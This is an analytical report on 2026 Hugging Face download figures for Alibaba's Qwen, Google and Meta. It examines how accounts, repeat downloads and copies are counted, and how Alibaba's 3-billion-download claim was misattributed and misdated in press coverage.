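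Google's and Meta's totals may include more repeats than Qwen's. As of October 2025, BERT made up 64 percent of Google's all-time downloads, and RoBERTa, Meta's 2019 variant of BERT, made up 48 percent of Meta's, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. Both are old, small models of the kind that forgotten software keeps loading. If they still make up similar shares, removing repeats might reduce Google's and Meta's totals more than Qwen's and increase Qwen's lead.

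But Qwen has small models too. Qwen3-0.6B, with about 600 million parameters, was the only text-generating model in the top ten of Friedman's snapshot. A programmer who needs a modern language model for an automatic test has good reason to choose one like it, because it loads quickly and works the same way as larger Qwen3 models. Nobody has published figures on how many of its downloads come from tests.

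Meta requires people to accept its conditions before they can download its Llama models, so a program on a new machine can't fetch the weights unless somebody has given it the login details of an approved account. This probably discourages some automated downloads. It also gives people a reason to download a copy from another account without this requirement, and those downloads count for Meta only when they are grouped by the model's origin.

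The best evidence on whether repeat downloads explain Qwen's lead is a ranking by Longpre and colleagues that excludes them and covers models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The Qwen account had 4.6 percent of downloads. No Google or Meta account reached the top ten, and tenth place had 2.2 percent, so Qwen had at least twice the share of any single account of either company. Its lead among newer models is therefore unlikely to come only from repeat downloads.

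The ranking can't confirm a fivefold or ninefold lead in 2026, because it ends a year earlier and leaves out BERT, RoBERTa and every other older model. It also puts Qwen well behind DeepSeek, which had 9.6 percent, and lmstudio-community, which had 16.4 percent and mostly repackages other developers' models for personal computers.

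## Which accounts and models make up each company's total?

Google and Meta each have at least four accounts on the Hub, while Alibaba keeps almost all its Qwen models in one. Google's total depends on which accounts are counted, because some of the less obvious ones hold old models that software still downloads constantly.

### Four accounts for Google, one for Qwen

*Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* groups accounts by the company behind them. The shares are of each company's all-time downloads on 1 October 2025:

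| Company | Accounts | Largest shares |
|---|---|---|
| Google | google, google-bert, google-t5, albert | BERT 64%, T5 6.8%, ALBERT (a lighter relative of BERT) 3.2% |
| Meta | FacebookAI, facebook, meta-llama | RoBERTa 48.3%, Llama 9% |
| Alibaba | Qwen, Alibaba-NLP, thenlper and four smaller ones | Qwen 81.5%, Alibaba-NLP 9.5%, thenlper 7.7% |

With all accounts and years included, Google was the most downloaded publisher on the Hub, Meta was second and Alibaba was twelfth. The google account holds about a quarter of Google's all-time downloads, and meta-llama holds about a tenth of Meta's. The Qwen account holds more than four fifths of Alibaba's.

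Grouping accounts takes some judgement. The article counts bartowski, who makes many quantized copies of models, under LM Studio because he calls himself the company's official model curator, although he works mainly for another firm. It lists the account intfloat as an individual in China, although its owner made the models at Microsoft. Meta has since added another account, meta-models, for Muse Glimmer.

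The August comparison is also between one Alibaba brand, Qwen, and two whole companies, Google and Meta. If Alibaba's other accounts still had the same share of downloads as in October 2025, they would add about 460 million to Qwen's 2.045 billion. They probably add much less, because the Qwen account has grown so fast.

### What the August totals seem to leave out

Press coverage of the August report doesn't list the accounts behind each total. Constellation Research quotes a passage that compares the number of Qwen derivatives with "Meta's total footprint" and then with "the Llama repositories specifically", so Hugging Face treated Llama as only part of Meta when it counted derivatives. Hugging Face may not have used the same list of accounts for downloads.

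Meta's total of 227 million downloads looks too small to cover all its accounts. It averages 32 million a month. In October 2025, Meta ranked just above the publisher sentence-transformers, which had about 3.8 billion all-time downloads. Spread evenly over every month since January 2019, 3.8 billion downloads come to about 46 million a month, and traffic on the Hub has grown greatly since then. Unless RoBERTa and Meta's other old models suddenly lost most of their downloads, they can't all be in the August total.

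Llama alone could account for most of Meta's 227 million downloads. MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026* (2026), a study on a software vendor's blog, added up downloads of the 1,000 most downloaded models by account on 29 April. The meta-llama account had 29.6 million, close to the August report's monthly average for all of Meta. AI World counted more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025, or at least 42 million a month. A modest decline from that rate would also give roughly the August figure.

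The download counts in MoClaw's study are labelled as lifetime totals, but they must be 30-day counts. Its 1,000 models had only 2.16 billion downloads between them, while the Hub had already passed 45 billion all-time downloads the previous October. Qwen's lead over meta-llama is also given in the text as about six times, although the study's own figures give 13.5. The account totals are more trustworthy than the commentary because they come from the Hub's public data and are plausible for one month.

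Google's August total has the same problem as Meta's. MoClaw gives Google 104.2 million downloads in the 30 days to 29 April. The study sorts models by the first half of the repository's name, so this figure should cover only the google account, not google-bert. The August report's company-wide average is 60 million a month. April may have been a busy month, since the Qwen account had 399.4 million downloads, compared with an average of 292 million. But if Google's April figure was above average by the same proportion, its main account would still average 76 million a month. So the August total probably leaves out google-bert, and perhaps some models in the main account too.

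Hugging Face may have left out repositories that don't declare their number of parameters, because its report breaks downloads down by model size. This could also explain the extra 16 million downloads in The Next Web's second total for Qwen, which is 2,061 million "including every repository". Such a rule would hardly affect Qwen, whose models are recent, but it could remove more from Google and Meta, because older repositories more often lack a declared size. It wouldn't explain the absence of BERT, however, if BERT's main repositories do declare their size. Hugging Face could resolve the question by publishing the list of repositories it counted.

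### Who gets the credit for a copy?

A total for all of a company's accounts still leaves out copies of its models that other people upload. The AI Wire reports that the Hub had 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models in August, of which Qwen had published only 54.

To count downloads by origin, a program has to trace each copy back to the original model. If each model's page lists its base model, the program can follow the links from enginetown's version of Qwen3.6-27B to Unsloth's and then to Alibaba's original, and add all three sets of downloads to Alibaba's total.

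The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) calculates each company's share of downloads from Model Pulse, a daily record of the Hub's 30-day download counts for all actively used models. For September 2026, it puts Qwen's share of tracked language-model downloads at 51 percent and Meta's at 4.6 percent. Qwen's share was 7 percent in July 2024 and 29 percent in September 2025.

Meta's 4.6 percent share is 40.8 million downloads, so the total must be about 887 million, of which Qwen has about 452 million. Copies uploaded by other accounts make up 38 percent of Qwen's downloads, or 172 million, which leaves about 280 million for Alibaba's own uploads. Such copies make up 70 percent of downloads for Mistral, a French company, and only 8 percent for OpenAI, so counting by uploader would remove most of Mistral's downloads but few of OpenAI's.

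Whether downloads are counted by uploader or by origin also affects who appears to publish the largest models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American models above 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were built from Chinese ones. The chip maker AMD uploaded many conversions of very large models but no original base model of that size. Downloads of these conversions count toward AMD's total by uploader, but mostly toward Chinese companies' totals by origin.

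Counting by origin can also be unfair. If a hospital spends a year training a Qwen model on medical records, every download of the result counts for Alibaba, just as every download of a copy that someone compressed in an afternoon does. Counting by uploader credits the hospital for its work, but it also credits whoever made the compressed copy with a model they didn't create.

The Stochastic Parrot describes itself as "machine-run" and credits an AI model, Claude Opus 5, as judge of the analysis, so its figures are worth comparing with other counts. It attributes 258 million September downloads to nreimers, the account of Nils Reimers, whose work is behind the sentence-transformers models. That is close to the 256 million shown on the public counter for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in late August. The program evidently traced that model back to an earlier one in Reimers's own account.

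The estimate for Qwen is harder to confirm. MoClaw found 399 million downloads for the Qwen account in April, well above the 280 million that the Stochastic Parrot's figures imply for September. But MoClaw counts every type of model, while the Stochastic Parrot counts only language models and may leave out Qwen's embedding, speech and image-reading models. The 51 percent and the 38 percent both depend on the Stochastic Parrot's analysis alone, including its definition of a language model.

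### Did Hugging Face count by uploader?

Qwen's total of 2.045 billion downloads probably excludes other people's copies of its models. If the total included them, and they made up 38 percent of it, the Qwen account itself would have averaged only 181 million downloads a month, less than half of what MoClaw found for April.

The second total of 2,061 million doesn't seem to add these copies either, because they would raise the first total by far more than 16 million. At 38 percent, adding them would bring Qwen to about 3.3 billion. (This happens to be close to Alibaba's own claim of more than 3 billion, but a similar number doesn't show that Alibaba used this method.)

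For Meta, adding copies probably changes the total less than adding its old accounts does. Meta's September count by origin, 40.8 million, is only a quarter higher than its monthly average in the August report. The count by origin was 50.7 million a year earlier, and it fell while the total for all developers rose 2.8 times. Meta's share therefore shrank both because Llama downloads fell and because downloads of other developers' models grew very fast.

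### Google's other 199 million

The Stochastic Parrot also credits Google with 199 million downloads in September, more than three times its monthly average in the August report. This figure appears to cover only models outside the language-model count. The same ranking puts nreimers first with 258 million, Google second, and BAAI, a Chinese research institute, third with 168 million. If it included language models, Qwen would be first with at least 452 million.

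On that reading, the 199 million downloads come largely from the kind of model that the August total seems to leave out. BERT is the obvious candidate, since it made up 64 percent of Google's all-time downloads in 2025. In the ranking, Google's count also includes downloads of other people's versions of its models. If someone trains BERT to sort customer complaints and uploads the result, each download of that version adds to Google's count.

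The different periods also contribute to the gap, but less. Downloads of the tracked language models grew 2.8-fold in a year, or about 9 percent a month. September is about five months after the middle of the August report's period, so growth at that rate would raise Google's 60 million to about 92 million. Downloads of old models such as BERT probably grow more slowly. Most of the gap must come from the choice of models and from counting by origin.

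The monthly figures below are in millions. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Count | Qwen | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| August report, January–July average | 292 | 60 | 32 |
| MoClaw, main account only, April | 399 | 104 | 30 |
| The Stochastic Parrot, language models by origin, September | 452 | – | 41 |
| The Stochastic Parrot, other models by origin, September | – | 199 | – |

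### How far could Qwen's lead shrink?

Applying the October 2025 shares to the August totals gives a rough upper estimate of Google's downloads. If Google's 418 million downloads cover only its main account, and that account still has 26 percent of the company's downloads, Google's full total would be about 1.6 billion. Qwen would then have 1.3 times as many downloads as Google, instead of 4.9 times. This almost certainly overstates Google's total, because BERT collected its downloads over many years and newer models now make up more of the Hub's traffic.

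The September figures are a better guide. If the August report's 60 million monthly downloads for Google are all of language models, none of them are among the 199 million, and Google's combined total would be about 260 million a month. Qwen's 452 million, which excludes its embedding and other specialised models, would still be about 1.7 times as many. To match Qwen, Google would need 253 million language-model downloads a month, or 29 percent of the tracked total. Qwen and Meta together already have 56 percent, so that would leave only 15 percent for DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and everyone else.

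Meta can't have caught up with Qwen either. If BAAI really was third among the other models, Meta had fewer than 168 million downloads in that group, which would put its total below 209 million, less than half of Qwen's.

Qwen comes first under either method in 2026, but a ninefold lead over Meta or a fivefold lead over Google seems to require leaving out most of those two companies' older models. That is reasonable for a reader who wants to know which company's chatbot-style models developers choose today, since BERT's downloads reveal little about that. A reader interested in whose work runs inside existing software should include BERT.

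### Small models carry the totals

Models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads. As theCUBE Research points out, this covers only repositories that declare a parameter count. The true share may be higher. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* filled in many missing sizes by hand and found 92 percent for the 50 largest publishers in October 2025:

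| Size of model | Share of the 50 publishers' downloads |
|---|---|
| under 100 million parameters | 40% |
| under 200 million | 70% |
| under 500 million | 86% |
| under 1 billion | 92% |

Few of these small models write text. Text encoders, which read text to classify or search it, received more than 45 percent of downloads, while decoders, the type that includes Qwen, Llama and Gemma, received 9.5 percent.

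In the smallest category, models with fewer than 100 million parameters, Chinese publishers had 130 million downloads and American publishers had 7.05 billion. The gap was much narrower among models above 7.5 billion parameters, where Chinese publishers had 31.8 percent of downloads and American publishers had 43.1 percent. "Small" therefore refers to a larger model for Qwen than for Google. A Qwen model with 600 million parameters is more than five times the size of Google's BERT.

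In October 2025, the most downloaded language model on the Hub was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which made up a fifth of Alibaba's all-time downloads. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, lists the five most downloaded Qwen3 models that December, which range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, was still among the ten most downloaded models of any kind in July 2026.

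Qwen's newer and larger models add surprisingly little:

| Repository | Parameters (billions) | Downloads (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 18.0 by 13 June |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 10.8 by 13 June |
| Qwen3.6-27B-FP8 | 27 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 5.3 |

Together these four had about 40 million downloads, or 2 percent of Qwen's total for the year. In Friedman's July snapshot, the nine models below all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in the top ten averaged 49 million downloads in 30 days. Even at half that average, Qwen3-0.6B would have received more downloads in one month than Qwen3.5-4B had since its release.

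Qwen's total appears to exclude its most popular recent model, Qwen3.8-27B. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), the model gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the Hub. Alibaba released it in August, after the seven months the report appears to cover.

Models above 70 billion parameters received only 3 percent of downloads in 2026. In the August report, they account for 9 percent of Meta's downloads and almost none of Google's, but 55 percent of DeepSeek's and 88 percent of Moonshot's.

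Moonshot's overall total is only a sixth of Meta's, but Moonshot has more of the downloads these percentages cover, with about 33 million (88 percent of its total) compared with Meta's roughly 20 million (9 percent).

The amount of data per download differs even more. If every download had transferred a complete model, Moonshot's 33 million downloads would have transferred over 60 times as many parameters as the 1.55 billion downloads of all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

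## Where does Alibaba's figure of 3 billion come from, and how was it reported?

Alibaba published the figure on the evening of 14 August 2026, in a Chinese-language announcement that it was releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-27B. The financial news site 东方财富网 reprints the full text in *阿里巴巴宣布开源Qwen3.8 Qwen的全球下载总量超30亿次* (2026). In one sentence near the end, Alibaba reports more than 460 Qwen models released, more than 3 billion downloads worldwide and more than 300,000 derivatives, and calls Qwen the most popular family of open models in the global AI community.

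The announcement gives no start date for the 3 billion and names no platform. It doesn't mention Google, Meta or Hugging Face's report. The Chinese phrase, 全球下载总量, means "total global downloads", which most naturally refers to all downloads since Alibaba released the first Qwen weights in 2023.

Alibaba's later English wording supports this reading. In a summary of its quarterly results on 20 August, Alibaba (2026) gave the same figure of more than 3 billion as the number of downloads "to date", again without naming a platform. The formal results that Alibaba filed with the Hong Kong stock exchange that day, *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026), include a section on AI models but no download figure.

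The number of models is the easiest of the three to check. 羊城派's *阿里千问下载量跃居全球第一，超越谷歌和Meta* (2026), an article from the app of a Guangzhou newspaper group, found about 458 models on the Qwen team's Hub page. Alibaba therefore seems to count every repository, including compressed versions such as Qwen3.6-27B-FP8. The number of derivatives is harder to confirm, since Hugging Face found only 151,448 on the Hub, about half Alibaba's figure.

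### Alibaba's earlier totals

Alibaba had announced download totals before, and was more precise about them in January 2026. The Hangzhou government reported the Qwen team's figure of 700 million on 13 January, and Alibaba Cloud later wrote that the total had passed one billion by 21 January. Both named Hugging Face as the platform. The 2025 figure in the table comes from 羊城派.

| Date | Total downloads claimed | Platform named |
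|---|---|---|
| 2025, when Qwen3 came out | 300 million | none |
| January 2026 | 700 million | Hugging Face |
| 21 January 2026 | over 1 billion | Hugging Face |
| 14 August 2026 | over 3 billion | none |

The two January figures are hard to reconcile. They are about a week apart but differ by 300 million downloads, which would take about a month at Qwen's average rate in the August report (292 million a month). The 700 million figure may already have been out of date, or the two totals may have covered different repositories.

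The 3 billion downloads very probably cover more than six months, although many news reports said they covered only six. By mid-February, six months before the announcement, Qwen had already passed 1 billion downloads on the Hub alone. Another 3 billion since then would have brought the total to more than 4 billion, and Alibaba would very likely have announced that total instead.

### Where did the six months come from?

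The first Chinese reports stayed close to Alibaba's wording. 钛媒体, a technology news site, published *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次* at 23:09 on 14 August and gave the 3 billion as a total. 华尔街见闻 used the same headline. 证券时报, a financial newspaper, followed the next morning with *阿里千问正式开源Qwen3.8系列模型*.

The three reports give the same numbers in almost the same words, so their source was probably Alibaba's own press material. All three credit the numbers to "public data", which makes the figure sound like something an outsider could look up, but none names a dataset. None of them mentions six months.

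The six-month period seems to have come from Bloomberg's reporting. In the article that Fortune carried on 15 August, Bloomberg reporter Rai wrote that Alibaba's models had "accumulated more than 3 billion global downloads in the past six months". Rai gives no source for that sentence. In the next, Rai cites an emailed statement from Alibaba, but only for the numbers of models and derivatives.

TNW and eWeek both trace the 3 billion to the same email. They are probably right, because Alibaba's announcement gives all three numbers together. But without the text of the email, it isn't clear whether Alibaba wrote "six months" or Bloomberg added it. By Alibaba's figures, Qwen went from 1 billion downloads to 3 billion between 21 January and 14 August, a little under seven months. A remark about that growth could have turned into a claim that all 3 billion downloads were recent, but this is only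 a guess.

Other outlets soon attributed the six-month period to Alibaba. The Indian newspaper Business Standard carried the Bloomberg story as *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), with a summary line that begins "Alibaba says" and includes the six months. Bloomberg's own text doesn't attribute the period to the company.

The claim then reappeared in China, now with the six-month period included. *阿里Qwen开源模型半年下载量突破30亿次，登顶全球首位* (钟, 2026), an article on the technology site IT168, presents it as an official Alibaba announcement. But the article lists the rivals Qwen beat as Meta, Alphabet and domestic competitors, as Bloomberg did, while Alibaba's announcement of 14 August names no rivals. The most likely explanation is that 钟 was working from a translation of the Bloomberg story.

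Some journalists repeated the six-month period but said where they got it. 羊城派 credits the period to "several media reports" and credits Alibaba only with the numbers of models and derivatives. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Overtakes Google and Meta With 3 Billion AI Model Downloads* credits the download figure to Bloomberg.

### How Alibaba's number became Hugging Face's

Rai gave Hugging Face's totals for Google and Meta almost immediately after the 3 billion, but left out its total of 2.045 billion for Qwen. A reader who didn't know the Qwen total could easily assume that all three numbers came from the same table.

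Several writers mistakenly credit the figure to Hugging Face. Zhang, in Global Times, attributes the 3 billion to Hugging Face's report. 설 (2026) does the same in *구글·메타 제쳤다"⋯中 알리바바 AI '큐웬', 6개월 만에 다운로드 30억회 돌파*, an article on the Korean news site iNews24, and cites Bloomberg, although Bloomberg hadn't attributed the figure to Hugging Face. *Over 3 Billion Downloads*, on the technology site it-daily, credits "analyses by" Hugging Face.

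Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* combines almost every version of the claim. It describes the 3 billion as "cumulative downloads over six months" and says Qwen overtook Meta and Google on Hugging Face.

The Global Times article is inconsistent about the period the report covers, which suggests an error. Zhang gives the 3 billion for six months, but later describes the sizes of American models in "the seven months covered by the report". Zhang also quotes Hugging Face as writing that Qwen has become "embedded in" developers' default workflow, where the other published quotations have "part of". The sentence seems to have been translated into Chinese and back, so Zhang may not have had the English report at hand.

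Journalists wrongly credited the 3 billion figure to Hugging Face, which made Alibaba's claim about its own product look like an outside measurement. This error matters more than a wrong date would, because Alibaba has an interest in reporting a large number and hasn't published how it arrived at this one.

### The accounts that kept the numbers apart

The Chinese newspaper China Daily gives the 2.045 billion as downloads from the Hub in 2026 and the 3 billion as a cumulative total "across all platforms". eWeek makes the same distinction. Both are much clearer than Bloomberg, but Alibaba's published wording doesn't contain the phrase "across all platforms". The journalists may have asked Alibaba, or they may have inferred it from the word "global" and the size of the gap between the two figures. We therefore need separate evidence to tell whether the 3 billion includes ModelScope and whether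 the two figures are consistent.

TNW's coverage was the most critical. Its headline says Qwen leads by a smaller margin than Alibaba claims, and the article gives both numbers and their sources. Darth Sahara repeated this account for Russian readers at iXBT.

Both articles wrongly describe Alibaba's figure as about a third larger than Hugging Face's, but 3 billion is 47 percent larger than 2.045 billion. TNW probably meant that Hugging Face's figure is about a third smaller than Alibaba's. TNW also says Alibaba's claim is based on the Hugging Face report, although the 14 August announcement doesn't cite that report.

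The main accounts compare as follows:

| Account | Period given for the 3 billion | Source given for the 3 billion | Includes the 2.045 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai, Bloomberg | past six months | none | no |
| Zhang, Global Times | past six months | Hugging Face | no |
| 钟, IT168 | past six months | Alibaba | no |
| 설, iNews24 | past six months | Hugging Face, via Bloomberg | no |
| China Daily | cumulative | none | yes |
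| TNW | none | Alibaba's email | yes |
| Darth Sahara, iXBT | none | Alibaba | yes |
| eWeek | cumulative | Alibaba's email, via Bloomberg | yes |

None of the accounts that include Hugging Face's own total for Qwen repeats the six-month claim. This may be because writers who saw both numbers had to ask why they differed, while those who saw only one had no reason to doubt it.

### "One of the largest foundations"

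Bloomberg also seems to have applied a quotation about derivatives to downloads. According to Rai, the report found that Alibaba's download data makes Qwen "one of the largest foundations of the open AI ecosystem". Constellation Research quotes a longer passage with a very similar phrase, "one of the largest foundations in the open model ecosystem". The next sentence of that passage gives the figure of 151,448 derivatives, and the passage doesn't mention downloads.

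The remark about developers' default workflow comes from the same passage. Just before it, Hugging Face writes that people add 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives to the Hub every day, which it takes as a sign that interest in Qwen doesn't depend only on new releases. Bloomberg's article, which is mainly about downloads, quotes the remark without this evidence.

The two versions of the "foundations" phrase differ slightly, so Hugging Face may have used it twice or edited the report after publication. But if Bloomberg was quoting the passage about derivatives, it attached Hugging Face's praise to the wrong evidence. The distinction matters because publishing a derivative takes deliberate work, while a download may be only an automated test.

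Later reports repeated Bloomberg's version. *Alibabas AI model Qwen tops global downloads ahead of Meta Google*, in Hong Kong's The Standard, attributes to Hugging Face the view that Qwen's "download volumes" make it one of the largest foundations. It also turns the remark about the default workflow into a prediction that developers will probably keep adapting and deploying the model.

### What the mixed comparison does to Qwen's lead

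Putting Alibaba's 3 billion next to Hugging Face's totals for the other two companies makes Qwen's lead look almost half as large again:

| | With Alibaba's 3 billion | With Hugging Face's 2.045 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen compared with Google (418 million) | 7.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Qwen compared with Meta (227 million) | 13.2 times | 9.0 times |

Qwen ranks first with or without the correction, so a headline that says only that it passed Google and Meta in 2026 is still accurate. The correction does change the size of the lead. A reader of the Bloomberg story would conclude that people download Qwen models more than 13 times as often as Meta's, which neither Alibaba nor Hugging Face claimed in its published figures.

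The periods don't match either. If the 3 billion is a running total, it covers about three years, while the Google and Meta totals start in January 2026. A fair comparison would use running totals for all three companies, and that could reverse the order. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* put Google first and Meta second for all-time downloads on the Hub in October 2025, ten months before Alibaba's announcement. Both were already above 3.8 billion.

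Most of those Google and Meta downloads are of old models such as BERT and RoBERTa, and few people who read that Qwen had overtaken Meta would have been thinking of RoBERTa. In January, the Qwen team made a narrower claim that was easier to defend. According to the Hangzhou government, the team said Qwen had passed Llama in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face by October 2025.

The team also claimed that Qwen had more downloads in December 2025 than the next eight developers combined. Its list of eight omits Google but includes Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and MiniMax, a much smaller Chinese company.

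## Which platforms does each figure include, and do the two numbers fit together?

Hugging Face's 2.045 billion covers downloads from the Hub alone, apparently from January to July 2026. Journalists describe Alibaba's 3 billion as a total for all platforms, and some point to ModelScope to explain the difference of 955 million. But Alibaba's earlier totals suggest that the 3 billion includes downloads from before 2026. That would be a simpler explanation, since the Hub alone could then account for nearly all of the 3 billion.

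### What does "globally" cover?

Hugging Face's figure almost certainly excludes downloads from other platforms, such as ModelScope, because the company can count only requests to its own servers.

It is less clear which platforms Alibaba's figure includes. China Daily and eWeek both say the Hub totals differ from the 3 billion because they exclude other platforms, including ModelScope, but neither quotes Alibaba on this. In its results summary of 20 August, Alibaba wrote only that people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times "globally". The word could describe where the users are rather than which sites they use. A total for the Hub alone would also be global, because people all over the world download from it.

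Neither that summary nor the 14 August announcement breaks down the 3 billion by platform, year or model, so its scope has to be worked out from other numbers.

### Is ModelScope large enough to fill the gap?

Hugging Face notes that Alibaba frequently updates Qwen on both ModelScope and the Hub. ModelScope's founder, Zhou Jingren, announced at its first developer conference in June 2025 that the platform had 16 million developers and more than 70,000 models (李, 2025, *魔搭社区2周年*). It had 1 million users in April 2023.

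Zhou calls ModelScope open, neutral and non-profit. Developers upload their own models, and Zhou says the platform doesn't interfere. More than 500 organisations had contributed by then, including Google, Nvidia and Chinese rivals of Alibaba such as DeepSeek and Tencent. Even so, a ModelScope total for Qwen would be Alibaba's count of its own product, whereas a Hugging Face total comes from an outside company.

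ModelScope had 16 million developers, more than the 13 million users Hugging Face reported for the Hub in 2025, but the Hub had more than 2 million models. If ModelScope had supplied all of the missing 955 million downloads, that would be about 60 Qwen downloads per developer. The Hub's total for Qwen in 2026 is 157 per user. Automated programs probably make many of the requests on both platforms, so the number of users doesn't rule out a large contribution from ModelScope.

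The two platforms may count downloads differently, which is a bigger problem. When someone downloads a model with 15 weight files and a config.json, the Hub normally counts one download, but a platform that counted every file would count at least 16. At that rate, 955 million downloads would represent fewer than 60 million complete copies of models. Adding ModelScope's count to the Hub's makes sense only if both use similar rules.

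### Other ways to get Qwen

羊城派 lists GitHub, a site for sharing code, as another place where Alibaba distributes Qwen. But Qwen's GitHub page directs visitors to Hugging Face or ModelScope for the weights, so it doesn't add a separate source of model downloads.

Other channels are harder to classify. Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, has its own model library, and downloads from it don't go through the Hub. But Ollama can also fetch a GGUF file directly from the Hub, which counts the request. Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, also hosts copies of models.

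| How someone gets a Qwen model | Does it add to Qwen's account on the Hub? |
|---|---|
| A program loads "Qwen/Qwen3.6-27B" from the Hub | yes |
| Ollama fetches Unsloth's GGUF copy from the Hub | no, it adds to Unsloth's |
| Ollama fetches a copy from its own library | no |
| A user downloads from ModelScope or Kaggle | no |
| A user talks to Qwen on Alibaba's chat site | no, because nobody downloads the model |

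A total for all platforms could include any of these except the last, but it would have to count each download only once. For example, if Alibaba added downloads made with Ollama to the Hub's total, it would have to leave out those that came from the Hub.

### Alibaba's earlier totals

In late September 2025, Alibaba's total was more than 600 million downloads worldwide, according to 环球网's *阿里通义7大模型霸榜全球开源前十,千问Qwen3-Omni登顶* (2025). That figure falls between the totals Alibaba gave at the release of Qwen3 and in January 2026. Most of these announcements also included a number of derivatives:

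| Date | Downloads | Derivatives | Scope given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of Qwen3, 2025 | 300 million | over 100,000 | none |
| Late September 2025 | over 600 million | over 170,000 | worldwide |
| 31 October 2025 | – | over 180,000 | Hugging Face |
| 13 January 2026 | 700 million | over 180,000 | Hugging Face, for downloads |
| 21 January 2026 | over 1 billion | – | Hugging Face |
| 14 August 2026 | over 3 billion | over 300,000 | worldwide |

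The total for 21 January is the most useful of these because it has an exact date and a named platform. Alibaba (2026) published it in March in a summary of its quarterly results.

The 3 billion figure has three main interpretations: downloads from all platforms over six months, downloads from the Hub since 2023, or downloads from all platforms since 2023. The estimates below are inferences from the published totals, and neither company has confirmed them.

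### Six months on all platforms

According to Rai, Bloomberg's figure covers downloads "in the past six months", which would require a very large number of downloads outside the Hub. Hugging Face's total probably covers seven months. Scaled down to six, it is about 1.75 billion, which leaves about 1.25 billion for other platforms. Even if Hugging Face's total covered only six months, other platforms would have supplied at least 955 million.

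Other platforms would then account for about 208 million downloads a month, compared with 292 million from the Hub. ModelScope's 16 million developers could perhaps generate that many, at 13 downloads each per month. But in September 2025, more than two years after the first Qwen release, Alibaba's worldwide total was only a little over 600 million. Other platforms would have had to supply twice that in half a year.

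Alibaba's own running total is an even stronger objection, because another 3 billion since February would have taken it past 4 billion by August.

### All time on the Hub

Alibaba's announced total rose from 1 billion on 21 January to 3 billion on 14 August, an average of about 9.8 million a day over 205 days. Hugging Face's 2.045 billion downloads from January to July average about 9.6 million a day over 212 days.

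These two rates are almost the same, although one comes from Alibaba's announcements and the other from Hugging Face's records. If Qwen had 1 billion Hub downloads on 21 January and gained 9.6 million a day afterwards, it would have had 2.98 billion on 14 August. Hub downloads alone would then be enough to reach Alibaba's figure, without any from ModelScope.

The match is partly luck, because both of Alibaba's totals are round numbers given as "more than". If the August total was 3.2 billion, the increase was 10.7 million a day, about 11 percent faster than the Hub's average. The daily rate also wasn't constant. Alibaba's totals rose by only about 3.5 million a day between late September and 21 January, so early January was probably slower than the average for 2026. In that case, more of the 2.045 billion came after 21 January than a constant rate would imply, and the Hub total would have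 been slightly above 3 billion by mid-August.

Starting the calculation from the gap gives the same result. If the 3 billion is a Hub total, Qwen must have had about 955 million downloads there before 2026. That falls to about 820 million if Alibaba included the first two weeks of August, which Hugging Face's report probably didn't. Both estimates fit the January total, which implies between 800 million and 1 billion downloads before 2026, depending on how many of the total came in the first three weeks of January.

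Alibaba's other January total fits less well. On 13 January, only eight days before the 1 billion total, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported the Qwen team's figure of 700 million downloads. A count starting from 700 million would have reached only about 2.75 billion on the Hub by 14 August, about 245 million short.

But 700 million looks too low. AI World counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for the smaller Qwen2.5 models alone. The 700 million was also reported with a count of more than 180,000 derivatives, the same as Alibaba's figure for the end of October, so the download total may date from then too.

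Alternatively, the 700 million may cover only language models. The same Xinhua report compared Qwen's downloads in December with those of eight other developers combined. Interconnects published a similar comparison for that month, counting only language models released since ChatGPT that it considered meaningful. If the Qwen team selected models in a similar way, its total would have left out embedding and speech models, among others. That could explain much of the 300 million difference, even if nothing unusual happened between 13 and 21 January.

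A total for the Hub also seems to exclude copies of Qwen uploaded by other people. According to the Stochastic Parrot, these copies made up 38 percent of Qwen's language-model downloads in September 2026. If that share had applied since 2023, and Alibaba's own uploads had received 3 billion downloads, the total including copies would be about 4.8 billion. Alibaba would have had good reason to announce the larger number if its count included copies.

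### All time on all platforms

A total for every platform since 2023 is also possible, because "more than 3 billion" doesn't say how much more. The table shows how many downloads would remain for other platforms, in millions, depending on Alibaba's exact total and on which January figure is right:

| | Hub had 1 billion on 21 January | Hub had 700 million on 13 January |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated Hub total on 14 August | 2,980 | 2,755 |
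| Left for other platforms if Alibaba's total was 3.0 billion | 20 | 245 |
| Left for other platforms if Alibaba's total was 3.5 billion | 520 | 745 |

If the total was almost exactly 3 billion and the better-supported January figure is right, other platforms would have supplied only about 20 million downloads in three years. ModelScope, Alibaba's own platform, had 16 million developers by June 2025, so even if all of those downloads came from ModelScope, they would average little more than one per developer. That is implausibly low for a platform where Alibaba regularly publishes its models. Either Alibaba left ModelScope out of the total or the real total was well above 3 billion.

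The second possibility can't be ruled out. A company with 3.5 billion downloads might write "more than 3 billion", especially if it hadn't updated the number recently. The Hub's own totals aren't exact either, as its all-time counts showed when they fell in June. A 5 percent error in a total of 3 billion would be 150 million downloads, far more than the 20 million in the table.

Still, the 3 billion fits best as an all-time total for the Hub. An all-time total for all platforms would also be consistent with Hugging Face's report, but only with an assumption about how far Alibaba's actual total exceeded 3 billion. Reading the figure as a six-month count conflicts with Alibaba's own totals.

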